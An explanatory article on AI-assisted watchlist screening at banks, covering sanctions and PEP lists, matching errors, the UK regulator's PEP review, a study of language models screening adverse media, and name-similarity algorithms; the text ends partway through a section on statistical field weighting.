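# Error rates, appeals and audits in AI watchlist screening

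## What watchlist screening is

Watchlist screening compares a person's name and identity details with lists of people who are under government sanctions, hold prominent public office, or are suspected of crime or terrorism. Banks screen new customers and keep screening them for as long as they hold an account. Governments screen travellers and visa applicants. Most of the work is deciding whether two records describe the same person. Names are poor evidence of this because many people share them, and a name written in Arabic or Cyrillic script has several accepted spellings in Latin letters (transliterations).

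Samira Haddad, an invented customer, is a pharmacist in Antwerp who was born in Tripoli, Lebanon, in March 1992. She applies online for a current account. One of the bank's sanctions lists includes Samira Hadad, also invented, who was born in Tripoli, Libya, in 1968 and moved money for an armed group. The two women are unconnected, but they have similar names and were both born in a city called Tripoli.

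Watchlist screening uses information that a bank collects when a customer applies for an account. Anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is and what risk she poses, before it accepts her. Under the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, the bank must collect at least her full name, place and full date of birth, nationalities and address, and verify her identity with a passport or an electronic identity. It must also establish what she wants the account for, whether she is under financial sanctions, and whether she is a politically exposed person (PEP), meaning someone who holds a prominent public function, or a relative or close associate of one. If the bank cannot complete the checks, it may not open the account, must end any existing relationship with her, and must consider reporting her to the authorities.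 These rules apply to new customers after July 2027, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*, but banks already run most of the same checks under older law.

### What a match means in law

The consequences of a match depend on the list, and a sanctions match is the most serious. European Union sanctions on named people freeze their assets and prohibit making funds available to them, even indirectly. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, restates this in a draft rule, *Article 29 Screening of customers and beneficial owners* (2026). In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which holds thousands of names. A bank that finds a true match must block the money, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets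 Control* (2026). The bank moves the funds into a separate interest-bearing account, where they still belong to the customer but she cannot touch them, and reports the blocking within ten business days. If the law forbids a transaction but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects the transaction instead of blocking the money. Some of OFAC's smaller lists forbid only particular dealings, such as buying a company's publicly traded securities.

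A bank may still accept a customer who matches a list of politically exposed persons (PEPs), but it must carry out extra checks, known as enhanced due diligence. Under European Union rules, a senior manager must approve the relationship, and the bank must establish where the customer's wealth and funds come from and monitor the account more closely.

Adverse media is looser still, since no authority keeps the list. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines it as public information that a bank would consider relevant to managing financial crime risk. A news report linking a customer to fraud prompts inquiry, and the bank largely decides what happens next. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, has no general requirement to screen every customer against the news, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance for Complying with the CDD Rule*.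 A summary of FinCEN's answers on JD Supra adds that bad press alone does not require a bank to file a suspicious activity report.

Terrorist lists fall partly under sanctions law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the global standards against money laundering, requires countries to apply the United Nations' terrorism sanctions, according to The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus*. Among travel lists, a match to the US no-fly list keeps a passenger off the aircraft, while a match to a lesser list means a more thorough search at the airport. The government agencies that hold travel lists generally do not publish them, so travellers cannot check whether they are listed, whereas bank customers can search OFAC's list.

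The same person can appear on several lists and set off a separate alert from each (Osterrieder, 2026). *Sanctions Screening*, Osterrieder's set of university teaching slides, gives a size of 10,000 to 25,000 entries for a typical sanctions list and 3 to 10 million for a PEP database. The slides cite no source for these figures, so they are only a guide to scale.

### From form to decision

Screening at a bank has seven stages: the list, a search for candidates, a similarity score, an alert, a first review, a second review and a decision. The bank first assembles its lists. Many banks buy the government lists from a vendor, which merges them and adds spelling variants. These banks also add internal lists of people they distrust. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (Wolfsberg Group, 2019) warns that a vendor's copy can lag behind the official one.

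When Haddad submits her form, the software first picks out the entries that look or sound at all like hers, because a detailed comparison with every entry would take too long. It then scores each candidate. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's public search page combines Jaro-Winkler, which measures how many letters two names share and in what order, with Soundex, which turns a name into a code for its sound. "Haddad" and "Hadad" have the same Soundex code, and Jaro-Winkler gives the two full names about 97 out of 100. The bank's system raises an alert when a score is above a threshold the bank has set. If the threshold is 85, Haddad's application stops and goes to a person.

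At this point the bank knows only that two strings of text resemble each other. The Wolfsberg Group stresses that an alert alone does not indicate sanctions risk. The first reviewer checks whether the match is real by comparing every detail in the list entry with everything the bank knows about the customer. Under OFAC guidance revised on 9 September 2026, the reviewer looks at dates of birth, nationalities, identity numbers and addresses, asks the customer for more documents if necessary, and may let the business go ahead if she can reasonably determine that the match is not valid. OFAC used to tell firms that found several similarities to call its hotline. It now states that it does not confirm matches or false positives, so the firm must decide.

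Haddad's case should be easy because the two women are 24 years apart in age and have different nationalities. But both records list "Tripoli" as the place of birth, and a hurried reviewer could count that as a second point of agreement. Some banks therefore have a second person approve the first reviewer's conclusion, which the Wolfsberg Group calls four-eye review. Here both reviewers clear the alert, meaning they decide that the customer is not the listed person and no further check follows. The bank then opens the account.

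A customer cleared of a false match may trigger the same alert again. Under the European Union's regulation, banks must repeat the sanctions check whenever the authorities add a new name, and banks commonly screen cross-border payments before sending them. A bank can put the customer on what the industry calls a "good guys" list, which suppresses alerts that reviewers have already found to be false.

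Software has long generated the alerts, and people have reviewed them. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* explains that human intervention "becomes critical" at that point because programs flag transactions that have nothing to do with a sanctions target. Language models, which process ordinary text, can help with both steps. They can judge whether two spellings could be the same name, compare a customer's file with a list entry and draft the reasons for clearing the alert, or read news stories to work out whether the accused person is the customer.

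The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the same regulation, allows banks to make decisions using AI systems if those systems use only data from the customer checks. A decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to raise or lower the level of checks, needs meaningful human intervention. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it is a decision to report her to the authorities. The rule covers refusals, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that clears an alert on an existing customer, because nothing changes for her and nobody has an obvious reason to review the decision.

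### Three errors

A false match is an alert on someone who is not the listed person, like the alert on Haddad. It harms the customer most. Osterrieder's slides describe a hypothetical $4,200 transfer that a bank holds for three days and then sends on without compensation. The harm is greater if the reviewer wrongly confirms the match, because the bank then freezes the money, and in the United States the customer has to apply to OFAC for a licence to release it. The bank also loses reviewers' time.

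A missed match is a listed person whom the system does not flag, or whose alert a reviewer wrongly clears. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), by OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces UK financial sanctions, describes a British case in which both happened. On 6 February 2023 a British citizen under UK sanctions against Russia opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, with a genuine UK passport. The name on the passport differed from the listed name by one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, one changed letter in the surname, and a missing middle name. The changed letters were ordinary alternatives in transliteration from Russian, but the sanctions software raised no alert.

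The bank's PEP screening did raise an alert the next day, because it used a commercial list that contained the variant spelling. A reviewer took up that alert on 20 February and found that the customer was under sanctions, but mistakenly concluded that both the UK and the European Union had since removed the person from their lists, when only the European Union had. The account stayed open until 24 February, when an investigation of a related account exposed the error, and it received £75,000 in those last four days. The bank paid a penalty for this. OFSI found that the 24 payments had weakened the restrictions on the customer, so the failure also harmed the policy that the sanctions served.

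A listing error is a correct match to an entry that is itself wrong, outdated or unjustified. It harms the listed person, and better matching cannot fix it because the software and reviewers have already matched the person correctly. In 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and organisations from its main list, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Some of the people had died, some of the organisations were defunct, and some targets had been listed for more than 20 years. OFAC also resolved 18 sets of duplicate entries and improved the identifying details in 22 others. Old entries like these harm people who are not on the list as well. If the entry for Hadad gave no date or country of birth, the reviewer would have little information to rule out Haddad.

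### Why firms prefer a false match

The penalties for the two matching errors are very unequal. American sanctions law imposes strict liability, so OFAC can fine a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a sanctioned person. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation. British law now does the same. Bank of Scotland had screening in place and received the full 50% discount for promptly reporting itself, but still paid £160,000 over payments worth £77,383.

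A bank that stops the wrong person faces no comparable penalty. According to Osterrieder, the law protects banks that delay a payment in good faith, and regulators rarely penalise excessive screening. If clearing an alert costs ten dollars of a reviewer's time, then at the maximum American penalty a bank would break even by clearing 37,770 false matches to prevent a single violation. This calculation leaves out the time those 37,770 customers lose.

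Several things limit this preference, though together they come nowhere near balancing a six-figure penalty. Reviewers who clear hundreds of alerts a day start to take shortcuts, as Osterrieder describes, and those who have learned that alerts are nearly always false are more likely to clear a true one. Past some point, lowering the threshold therefore causes missed matches too. Regulators also do not require an alert on every resemblance. OFAC lets firms leave out "weak aliases", such as nicknames, as a risk-based choice, and its acceptance of a reasonable determination leaves some room for honest mistakes. The right to an explanation in the European rules may also make a wrongful refusal somewhat more expensive.

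Because costs are divided this way, it matters which people the systems flag by mistake and how those people can contest the result. What an audit can show matters equally, because the bank has nothing to review when a listed person never triggers an alert.

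## How people get onto the lists

Governments and international bodies decide whom to name on their sanctions lists. The United Nations Security Council, OFAC, the European Union and the UK Treasury all publish such lists, and each can amend or remove its own entries. Lists that name the same person may spell the name differently and give different details, as Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. Some non-democratic governments also use their lists to name activists and journalists, according to OpenSanctions, a German company that compiles watchlist data from many countries and publishes its sources.

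Private companies supply the names on lists of politically exposed persons (PEPs). The law describes a set of offices, and anyone who holds one is a PEP, whether or not anybody has recorded their name. OpenSanctions reports that most countries keep no official database of these people. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *What the papers say*, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) decided in 2013 against government lists of named domestic office-holders, but thought countries could reasonably list the functions that count. The European Commission has published such a list of functions for each member state.

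### Who counts as politically exposed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) defines a politically exposed person (PEP) as "an individual who is or has been entrusted with a prominent public function". Its examples in *Politically exposed persons (recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013) are heads of state, senior politicians, senior government, judicial and military officials, executives of state-owned companies and important party officials. The definition excludes middle-ranking and junior staff. PEPs face extra checks because they can abuse their position to take bribes and launder the proceeds. The FATF calls the checks preventive and says that refusing a customer simply for being a PEP is contrary to the standard.

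*Recommendation 12*, published by the FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, reproduces the FATF standard, which treats foreign and domestic politically exposed persons (PEPs) differently. For a foreign PEP, a bank must have systems to recognise the person and must always carry out enhanced due diligence. For a domestic PEP, or a senior official of an international organisation, the bank need only take reasonable measures to find out whether the customer is one, and must carry out enhanced due diligence only if the relationship carries a higher risk. The FATF made the foreign rules mandatory in 2003 and added the domestic ones in 2012.

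Whether a politically exposed person (PEP) counts as domestic or foreign depends on which country gave them the office. A British member of parliament is a domestic PEP at a bank in London and a foreign one at a bank in Paris, where she is always high risk under the FATF standard. The FATF notes that a bank may not know what a foreign official of a given rank normally earns, which makes an unexplained fortune harder to recognise.

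The requirements also cover family members and close associates. The FATF defines these groups loosely, as relatives by blood, marriage or partnership and anyone closely connected to the office-holder "socially or professionally". The definitions do not specify whether a cousin or an old friend counts, so national regulators, banks and database companies decide for themselves.

### When the status ends

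The FATF definition includes the words "or has been" but sets no date when the status ends. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, explains the legal rule in *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025). A bank must keep applying extra checks for at least 12 months after a PEP leaves office, and may continue longer only to address a risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. Relatives become ordinary customers on the day the office-holder leaves office. Under the rules of the Central Bank of the UAE, office-holders and their relatives do not lose the status simply because the office has ended, although the central bank accepts that it may be wrong to keep applying it long after the person has lost influence.

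Databases label people as politically exposed persons (PEPs) for longer than UK law does. According to OpenSanctions' *How we represent political office-holders*, the company keeps the label on holders of national and intergovernmental posts for 20 years after they leave, and on everyone else for five. If it has no end date for a post and cannot assume that the source lists only current office-holders, it keeps the label for 40 years after the post began, or for 120 years after the person's birth. A minister who left office in 2024 could therefore be an ordinary customer under UK law in 2025 and still be labelled a PEP in 2043. The record shows that the post has ended, so a bank can filter such people out, but a bank that relies on the label alone will keep asking former ministers about their savings.

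### How a database is compiled

The FATF neither requires banks to use commercial databases nor regards them as sufficient. Many banks use them anyway, and people who objected to their entries have sued the database companies. OpenSanctions is a useful example because anyone can see where its names come from. Its *Politically Exposed Persons Datasets* listed 730,851 people from 238 sources on 3 December 2026. The largest source was Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, with 374,612 records. Others included a Brazilian government register (119,859), a Spanish ministry's list of mayors and councillors (94,357), the French interior ministry's list of mayors (68,757) and the UK House of Commons (1,685). The same person can appear in several sources, so these figures overlap.

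The Spanish and French lists go far beyond the law's "prominent" functions, and many of the people on them run small towns. OpenSanctions labels posts by level of government, so a bank can leave out the municipal ones. But new posts enter the data before staff have classified them, and the company advises banks to exclude the kinds they do not want instead of selecting the kinds they do. Following this advice avoids missed matches but produces some extra alerts on minor officials. The software has found the right person in these cases, so the error is in the listing.

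Programs do most of the collecting, copying official pages every day, week or month, depending on the source. Staff decide which positions count. For example, OpenSanctions includes an adviser to Russia's president but not the president of a water polo club. The program that imports Wikidata also follows recorded family and personal links from one person to the next (OpenSanctions, 2022), so someone can enter the database because a Wikidata volunteer recorded a friendship.

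Each entry joins three records: a person, a position, and an "occupancy" with the dates the person held the position. The fuller version adds relatives, biographical details and spellings of the name in several scripts. A reviewer can then see which office makes the customer a PEP, if someone has filled in the dates.

Data on politicians is often incomplete. OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) describes politicians without birth dates or positions, and entries that are detailed for well-known American politicians but thin for politicians in smaller countries. New governments often redesign their websites, which can break the programs that copy data from them. OpenSanctions drops anyone for whom it has no date of birth, death or office, so its data can never trigger an alert for that person. The vendor First AML covers only 80 countries and jurisdictions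 in depth, and elsewhere lists only the most important posts, such as heads of state and members of parliament.

Thin entries also make it easy to confuse two people. Smith and colleagues studied about a million OpenSanctions records and found that the median record had five fields filled in and that only 13.8% gave any alias. One example is two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their fathers' names, addresses and national identity numbers differ, but OpenSanctions' rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. OpenSanctions has analysts compare such pairs side by side before it merges records. If an analyst merges two men by mistake, every bank that uses the data receives one entry with the details of both. Analysts can also wrongly keep two records of one man apart, and then each record lacks details that could have cleared his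 namesakes.

### What the UK regulator found in 2024

The FCA's *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024) is the best public evidence of what banks do with PEP status. Parliament ordered the review after its members complained of intrusive questions and being refused accounts. In August 2023 the FCA contacted over 1,000 UK PEPs and received 65 replies, mostly from parliamentarians. It used the replies to shape the review and help choose which firms to examine, but they cannot show how common the problems were because the respondents were few and self-selected.

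The FCA collected data from 36 firms with large numbers of PEP customers, which together held over 73% of UK main current accounts. It examined the policies of 15 of them, which held about 60%. It read 40 customer files at five of the 15 and interviewed three others. Of the files, 30 were on UK office-holders and their connections and 10 were on foreign PEPs. The FCA chose the 15 firms to include likely good and bad performers, so they are not a representative sample.

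| What the FCA found in firms' policies and procedures | Firms, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Definition of a PEP too broad, or not clearly based on risk | 4 |
| Definition of relatives and associates too broad, or not clearly based on risk | 4 |
| Poor procedures for ending the status | 5 |
| No proper assessment of the individual customer's risk | 2 |
| Rules on the extent of extra checks needed improvement | 10 |
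| Inadequate procedures for establishing source of funds and wealth | 2 |
| Rules on monitoring the relationship needed improvement | 6 |
| Rules on keeping customer information current needed improvement | 4 |
| Poor explanations of requests for information | 4 |
| Poor explanations of refusals and closures | 5 |
| Would refuse a UK PEP for that status alone | 0 |

One firm made both definition errors, so seven firms in all used definitions that were too broad. They included people such as international sports officials, board members of government-funded charities and officials of labour groups. One firm counted party candidates and union representatives as close associates. Another included aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews without explaining why, and a third routinely included "distant family members" such as cousins. Two of the four firms with broad PEP definitions also worded some of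 them so vaguely that the FCA could not tell whether they complied.

Firms were also slow to declassify people who had left office. Two would never declassify a former head of state or government. One continued the extra checks for four years beyond the 12 months, and one waited at least three years and then declassified only people whose posts it considered non-prominent. A fifth was replacing a five-year wait with one of at least 18 months. Four of these firms also delayed declassifying relatives, two for five years (one only where the office-holder was high risk), one for at least three years and one for at least 12 months. In the files, one firm could not show that it had considered declassifying three of eight customers who had left office years earlier. Another still classified a customer as a PEP after four years of inactivity.

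The review found less evidence for the complaints about intrusive requests. Only one of the 40 files (2.5%) showed a disproportionate request. The firm contacted a long-standing customer several times, and then the customer's employer, although it already knew enough about the customer's wealth and salary. Forty files from five firms are too few to rule out a wider problem. Nine firms had no practical guidance on what a lighter check would look like, seven lacked detailed guidance on checking funds and wealth, and three did not always use public information, although they had said in their policies that they would. The review also found that one firm did too little to establish the wealth of two high-risk customers, and that another had inadequate evidence of such checks in four of eight files.

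The 15 firms rarely rejected people or closed their accounts between 1 July 2022 and 30 June 2023. They had 8,234 UK politically exposed persons (PEPs) and 10,989 relatives and associates as customers in that period. Seven firms rejected or closed the account of at least one person from these groups. They rejected 34 PEPs and closed the accounts of 21, equivalent to about 0.7% of PEP customers. They also rejected 42 relatives and associates and closed the accounts of 25, equivalent to about 0.6% of customers in that group. One firm accounted for roughly 66% of all these cases.

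The firms attributed every case to financial crime concerns, but that category includes customers who did not supply the information a firm asked for, so an excessive request can end as a refusal for "financial crime". The FCA gave no refusal rate for ordinary customers for comparison, and some of the other firms among the 36 were restricting new PEP customers while they repaired their controls. One firm's standard letter to customers read, "we won't be able to tell you why your account(s) has been closed."

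### The lower starting point for UK office-holders

The law had already changed before the review appeared. Since 10 January 2024, UK firms have had to start by assuming that a domestic PEP presents a lower risk than a foreign one, and to apply lighter checks unless other risk factors are present. The FCA included this rule in new guidance on 7 July 2025, then revised the guidance on 15 July to add a missing passage stating that non-executive board members of civil service departments are not PEPs (FCA, *FG25/3*, 2025).

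The guidance defines British politically exposed persons (PEPs) narrowly. It excludes UK local government, every judge below the Supreme Court and, normally, civil servants below deputy permanent secretary. Family means a spouse or civil partner, parents, children and their partners, and siblings. A firm that uses a broader definition must justify it and record its reasons. In a lower-risk case, the firm can rely on information it already holds or can find publicly, let a less senior person approve the account, and ask relatives only for what it needs to establish the relationship. Domestic PEPs still receive enhanced due diligence in every case, which is more than the FATF standard requires.

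A lower starting point for risk could let a corrupt British politician through with too little scrutiny. The FCA says other facts can raise the risk again, such as credible allegations of bribery, unexplained wealth or influence over large public contracts. Some respondents to its consultation wanted to release relatives from the extra scrutiny only at the next scheduled review. The FCA refused because the law does not allow this, and suggested that firms watch for elections and ask customers to report changes. Firms that use a commercial database must understand how the vendor compiles it and make sure the people it flags meet the legal definition. For a bank using a database that keeps former ministers for 20 years, this duty matters more than the change in the starting point.

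### When a language model reads the news

Language models now help write entries. In March 2026 OpenSanctions released PoliLoom, a tool that uses a model to extract details such as birth dates and terms of office from Wikipedia articles and match them to politicians whose Wikidata records lack those details. A volunteer sees each proposal beside its source and accepts or rejects it. This works well for dates and offices because the volunteer can usually check them against a sentence in the source.

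News about wrongdoing is harder to check. Keyword searches return any page that contains a name and a suspicious word, so "arrested development of the project" looks like an arrest. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, replaced the keywords with a language model that runs the search itself. The system searches the web for a name, downloads the top ten results and selects each page's most relevant passages. The model then scores, from 0 to 1, its confidence that the page describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. It combines the evidence into one score, the Adverse Media Index, with a written justification.

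The researchers tested three models on four groups: prolific computer scientists, whom they assumed to be clean, PEPs, people on financial regulators' warning and penalty lists, and people on OFAC's main sanctions list. The average scores were:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| PEPs | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
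| Regulators' lists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned people | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models put the groups in the expected order, but the groups at the ends of the scale were easy to place. A search for a sanctioned person probably finds the announcement of the sanctions, and a search for a prolific scientist finds that scientist's own work. Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, has little online under her name, so a search would mostly return results about other people. The paper gives neither the number of names in each group nor error rates at a set threshold.

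The results for the regulators' lists are less encouraging. People on these lists averaged 0.179 on a scale that starts at zero, so at most 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or more. A bank that set its threshold at 0.5 would get no alert on at least 64% of the people whom regulators had warned about or penalised. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more politicians and scientists.

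The design is weak at confirming identity. The model judges whether a page describes "a person named" Samira Haddad, and a story about a different Samira Haddad meets that test. Adding a date of birth or an employer to the search can help, but Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still merge people who share a name, or fail to connect reports that spell one person's name differently. The system reads only English sources, misses pages that the search engine ranks too low, and gives old stories the same weight as new ones. The model may also invent a plausible justification, so the researchers want people to review the justifications, particularly when the stakes are high.

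In a conventional database, the entry exists before the customer applies, and the vendor can correct it for every bank at once. In a system like this, the agent writes the entry during the check, from whatever the search returns that day. The researchers had to store their search results to make the tests repeatable. A bank that runs the check live may get a different answer a month later, and a customer who persuades one bank that a story is about somebody else corrects only that bank's file.

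## How software decides that two names match

Screening software usually works in five steps. It cleans the text of the names, selects the list entries worth comparing with the customer, scores how similar the names are, drops pairs that score below a threshold, and compares birth dates and other identifiers. Reviewers see only the pairs that remain. Newer systems add statistical weighting or a language model, mostly in the later steps.

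### Cleaning the text

Before comparing names, the software converts them to a common form, so that "GARCÍA" in one record can match "Garcia" in another. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) prepared Turkish names for a screening test by converting them to lower case, replacing accented letters with plain ones and removing punctuation. The rules for converting to lower case depend on the language. Turkish has a dotted i and a dotless ı, each with its own capital, so English rules turn some Turkish capitals into the wrong letter.

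Cleaning can also expand abbreviations. For *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve Board wrote 17 replacements for organisation names, such as "limited" for "ltd", and 37 for addresses. Some replacements introduce errors. For example, "St." can mean "Street" or "Saint". People's names have fewer such patterns. Allen and Hatfield also expect cleaning to be less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists.

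Cleaning throws information away as well. Peña and Pena are two different Spanish surnames, and after cleaning they are identical.

### Narrowing the pairs to candidates

A bank with a million customers and a list of 10,000 people has 10 billion possible pairs. The quick search that picks out the plausible ones is known as blocking. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) gives two measures of how well the search works:

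reduction ratio = 1 − (candidate pairs ÷ all possible pairs)

pair completeness = true pairs among the candidates ÷ all true pairs

The reduction ratio has to be extremely high. At 99.99%, the bank in this example still has a million pairs to compare, and at 99.9% it has 10 million. Pair completeness limits the share of true matches the whole system can catch, because later steps can only lose true pairs. If the search finds 93% of the listed people, even a perfect scoring program and perfect reviewers will catch only 93%.

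OpenSanctions searches for names using short runs of letters, as Smith and colleagues describe. The surname of the former Libyan leader can be spelled "Gadhafi" or "Qaddafi". These spellings share three of their six two-letter pieces (ad, af and fi) and one of their five three-letter pieces (afi). A search that looked only at names with the same first letter would never compare them. The OpenSanctions index also covers passport, tax and telephone numbers, so a shared number can bring two records together when their names do not.

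Huyut tested this first stage with 1,200 invented customers, each modelled on a real listed person. The screen compared their names with those on the UK and EU sanctions lists and raised an alert on any entry scoring at least 85 out of 100, up to five alerts per customer. For 83 customers, it raised no alert on the right entry. In 62 of those cases, Huyut had written an Arabic name in its Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

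Reviewers see only the customers for whom the software raises an alert. If the software misses a match, nobody compares the customer's birth date or passport number with the watchlist entry, so a better reviewer, or a better language model in the reviewer's place, cannot correct the error.

Searches can miss many more matches when names differ completely. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) covers 114,230 organisations, or about 6.5 billion pairs. Among related companies whose names had no word in common, 93.2% of the links were missed by every search method in the study, including methods that did not use names. Company groups are harder to match than spelling variants, so this figure does not apply to people, but a sanctioned person who adopts an entirely new name poses the same problem.

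### Scoring the names

The software then gives each candidate pair a similarity score. Allen and Hatfield tested four widely used methods that compare letters: edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, token sort and token set. Some programs, including OFAC's search tool, also compare sounds.

**Edit distance**, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer name gives a similarity:

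edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer name)

Changing "Gadhafi" to "Qaddafi" takes two edits in seven letters, replacing G with Q and h with d, which makes the spellings 71% similar. Changing "Maria Garcia" to "Mario Garcia" takes one edit in 12 characters, counting the space, which makes them 92% similar.

**Jaro-Winkler** starts from the letters that both names contain in roughly the same place. If m is the number of these matching letters, t is half the number of them that appear in a different order, and a and b are the lengths of the names, then

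Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

where p is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four. "Gadhafi" and "Qaddafi" have five matching letters, all in order, and different first letters, so their score is (5/7 + 5/7 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.81. "Maria" and "Mario" have four matching letters, all at the start. Their Jaro score of 0.87 rises to 0.92, and averaging this with the perfect score for "Garcia" gives 0.96.

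The bonus for a shared beginning is based on the assumption that people rarely get the first letter of a name wrong. The software company Sanction Scanner's *Fuzzy Matching in Anti-Money Laundering Screening* makes the same assumption when it criticizes edit distance for treating every position alike. The assumption is reasonable for typing errors but fails for transliteration. For example, the first letter of Gadhafi's name in Arabic sounds like a g in Libya and a q in standard Arabic, so English spellings of the name can start with either letter.

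**Phonetic codes** represent how a name sounds. Soundex, the best known, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels along with h, w and y, and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit shared by similar sounds. It writes neighbouring repeats of a digit once and stops after three digits. "Gadhafi" becomes G310 and "Qaddafi" becomes Q310, so the codes differ, while "Maria" and "Mario" both become M600.

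**Token-based scores** compare whole words. Token sort puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before measuring edit similarity, so "Garcia Maria" and "Maria Garcia" score 100. Token set first separates the words that both names share. If S stands for the shared words, and A and B for the words left over in each name, then

token set = the highest of sim(S, S+A), sim(S, S+B) and sim(S+A, S+B)

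where sim is the edit similarity of the two strings. "Maria Garcia" therefore scores 100 against "Maria Garcia Lopez", which is useful when a form leaves out a middle name. A customer record that contains only "Garcia" also scores 100 against every Garcia on the list.

| Method | Gadhafi / Qaddafi (one man) | Maria Garcia / Mario Garcia (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 71 | 92 |
| Jaro-Winkler, average of name parts | 81 | 96 |
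| Soundex | Different codes | Same codes |
| Token set | 71 | 92 |

### Why no threshold works for both pairs

A bank that uses edit similarity must set its threshold at 71 or lower to catch Gadhafi, but above 92 to avoid a false match between the two Garcias. No threshold does both. The other methods in the table have the same problem, because each scores the two Garcias, who are different people, as more alike than the two spellings of Gadhafi's name. If both records include his first name, "Muammar", his edit similarity score rises to 87, which is still below 92.

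At a threshold of 85 on the surname alone, the bank misses Gadhafi and wrongly stops Maria Garcia. At 70 it catches him but still stops her. Lowering the threshold can add alerts but not remove them, so the bank needs other evidence to clear the false ones.

Firms use different thresholds. OFAC (2014) does not recommend a specific one because the facts of each search differ. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* gives a default of 84, and most customers choose 80, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 70, and gives 80 or 85 as options for banks that want fewer false matches.

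Thresholds are not comparable across products, because each product calculates its score differently. OpenSanctions advises a threshold of 50 for one of its older programs, which gives lower scores than its predecessor. A bank can also choose to use whichever OpenSanctions program is currently best, but its scores may then change significantly over time. Its error rates can change as a result, even if it keeps the same threshold.

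### The methods in OFAC's search tool

OFAC's public search page uses Soundex, Jaro-Winkler and a third algorithm added in January 2021, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). Allen and Hatfield identify the third as edit distance.

Before the upgrade, according to OFAC's explanation at the time, the tool scored a name in two ways. It compared the whole name with each listed name using Jaro-Winkler. It also split the name into parts, scored each part with Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and combined the results. It then showed the higher score, which makes alerts more likely. The vendor Salv uses the same rule in its product. In its example, a name scores 0.93 as a whole and 0.641 by its parts, and the product reports 0.93, just over a threshold of 0.92.

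Only the name affected the score. In the current tool the other fields still need matching characters, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), so a customer's birth date does not lower a high score. The minimum-score slider starts at 100, which returns only exact matches, so a search for "Samira Haddad" at that setting would not find "Samira Hadad".

### Comparing birth dates and other identifiers

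Banks' own systems often include fields other than the name in the score. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) reports a common Dutch practice that gives the name 70% of the weight and the date and place of birth 15% each. The name can match partially, but the date and place must match exactly to count.

With this weighting, if both records of Gadhafi have the same date and place of birth, he scores 0.7 × 71 + 30, or about 80. If the two Garcias were born on different days in different towns, they score 0.7 × 92, or about 64. Any threshold between 65 and 80 now gives the right answer for both pairs.

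The same formula does badly with Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp. Her name has an edit similarity of 92 with Samira Hadad's, and the formula counts the two Tripolis as one place of birth. The pair scores 0.7 × 92 + 15, or just under 80, almost the same as Gadhafi. Exact matching also penalises small mistakes, so if a clerk swapped the day and month in one of Gadhafi's records, his score would drop to 65.

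OpenSanctions' current program instead reduces the score when the two records differ in birth date, country, gender or address. The difference in gender alone would lower the score of Maria and Mario Garcia, but only if both records include gender.

### Weighing the fields statistically

The Dutch weights come from convention. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a way to derive weights from data, and much of the later work on matching records builds on it. The method needs two probabilities for each field: m, the chance that the field agrees when the records describe the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). In practice, programs add the logarithms of these factors. They treat pairs with a high total as matches and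 pairs with a low total as different people, and a person reviews the pairs in between.

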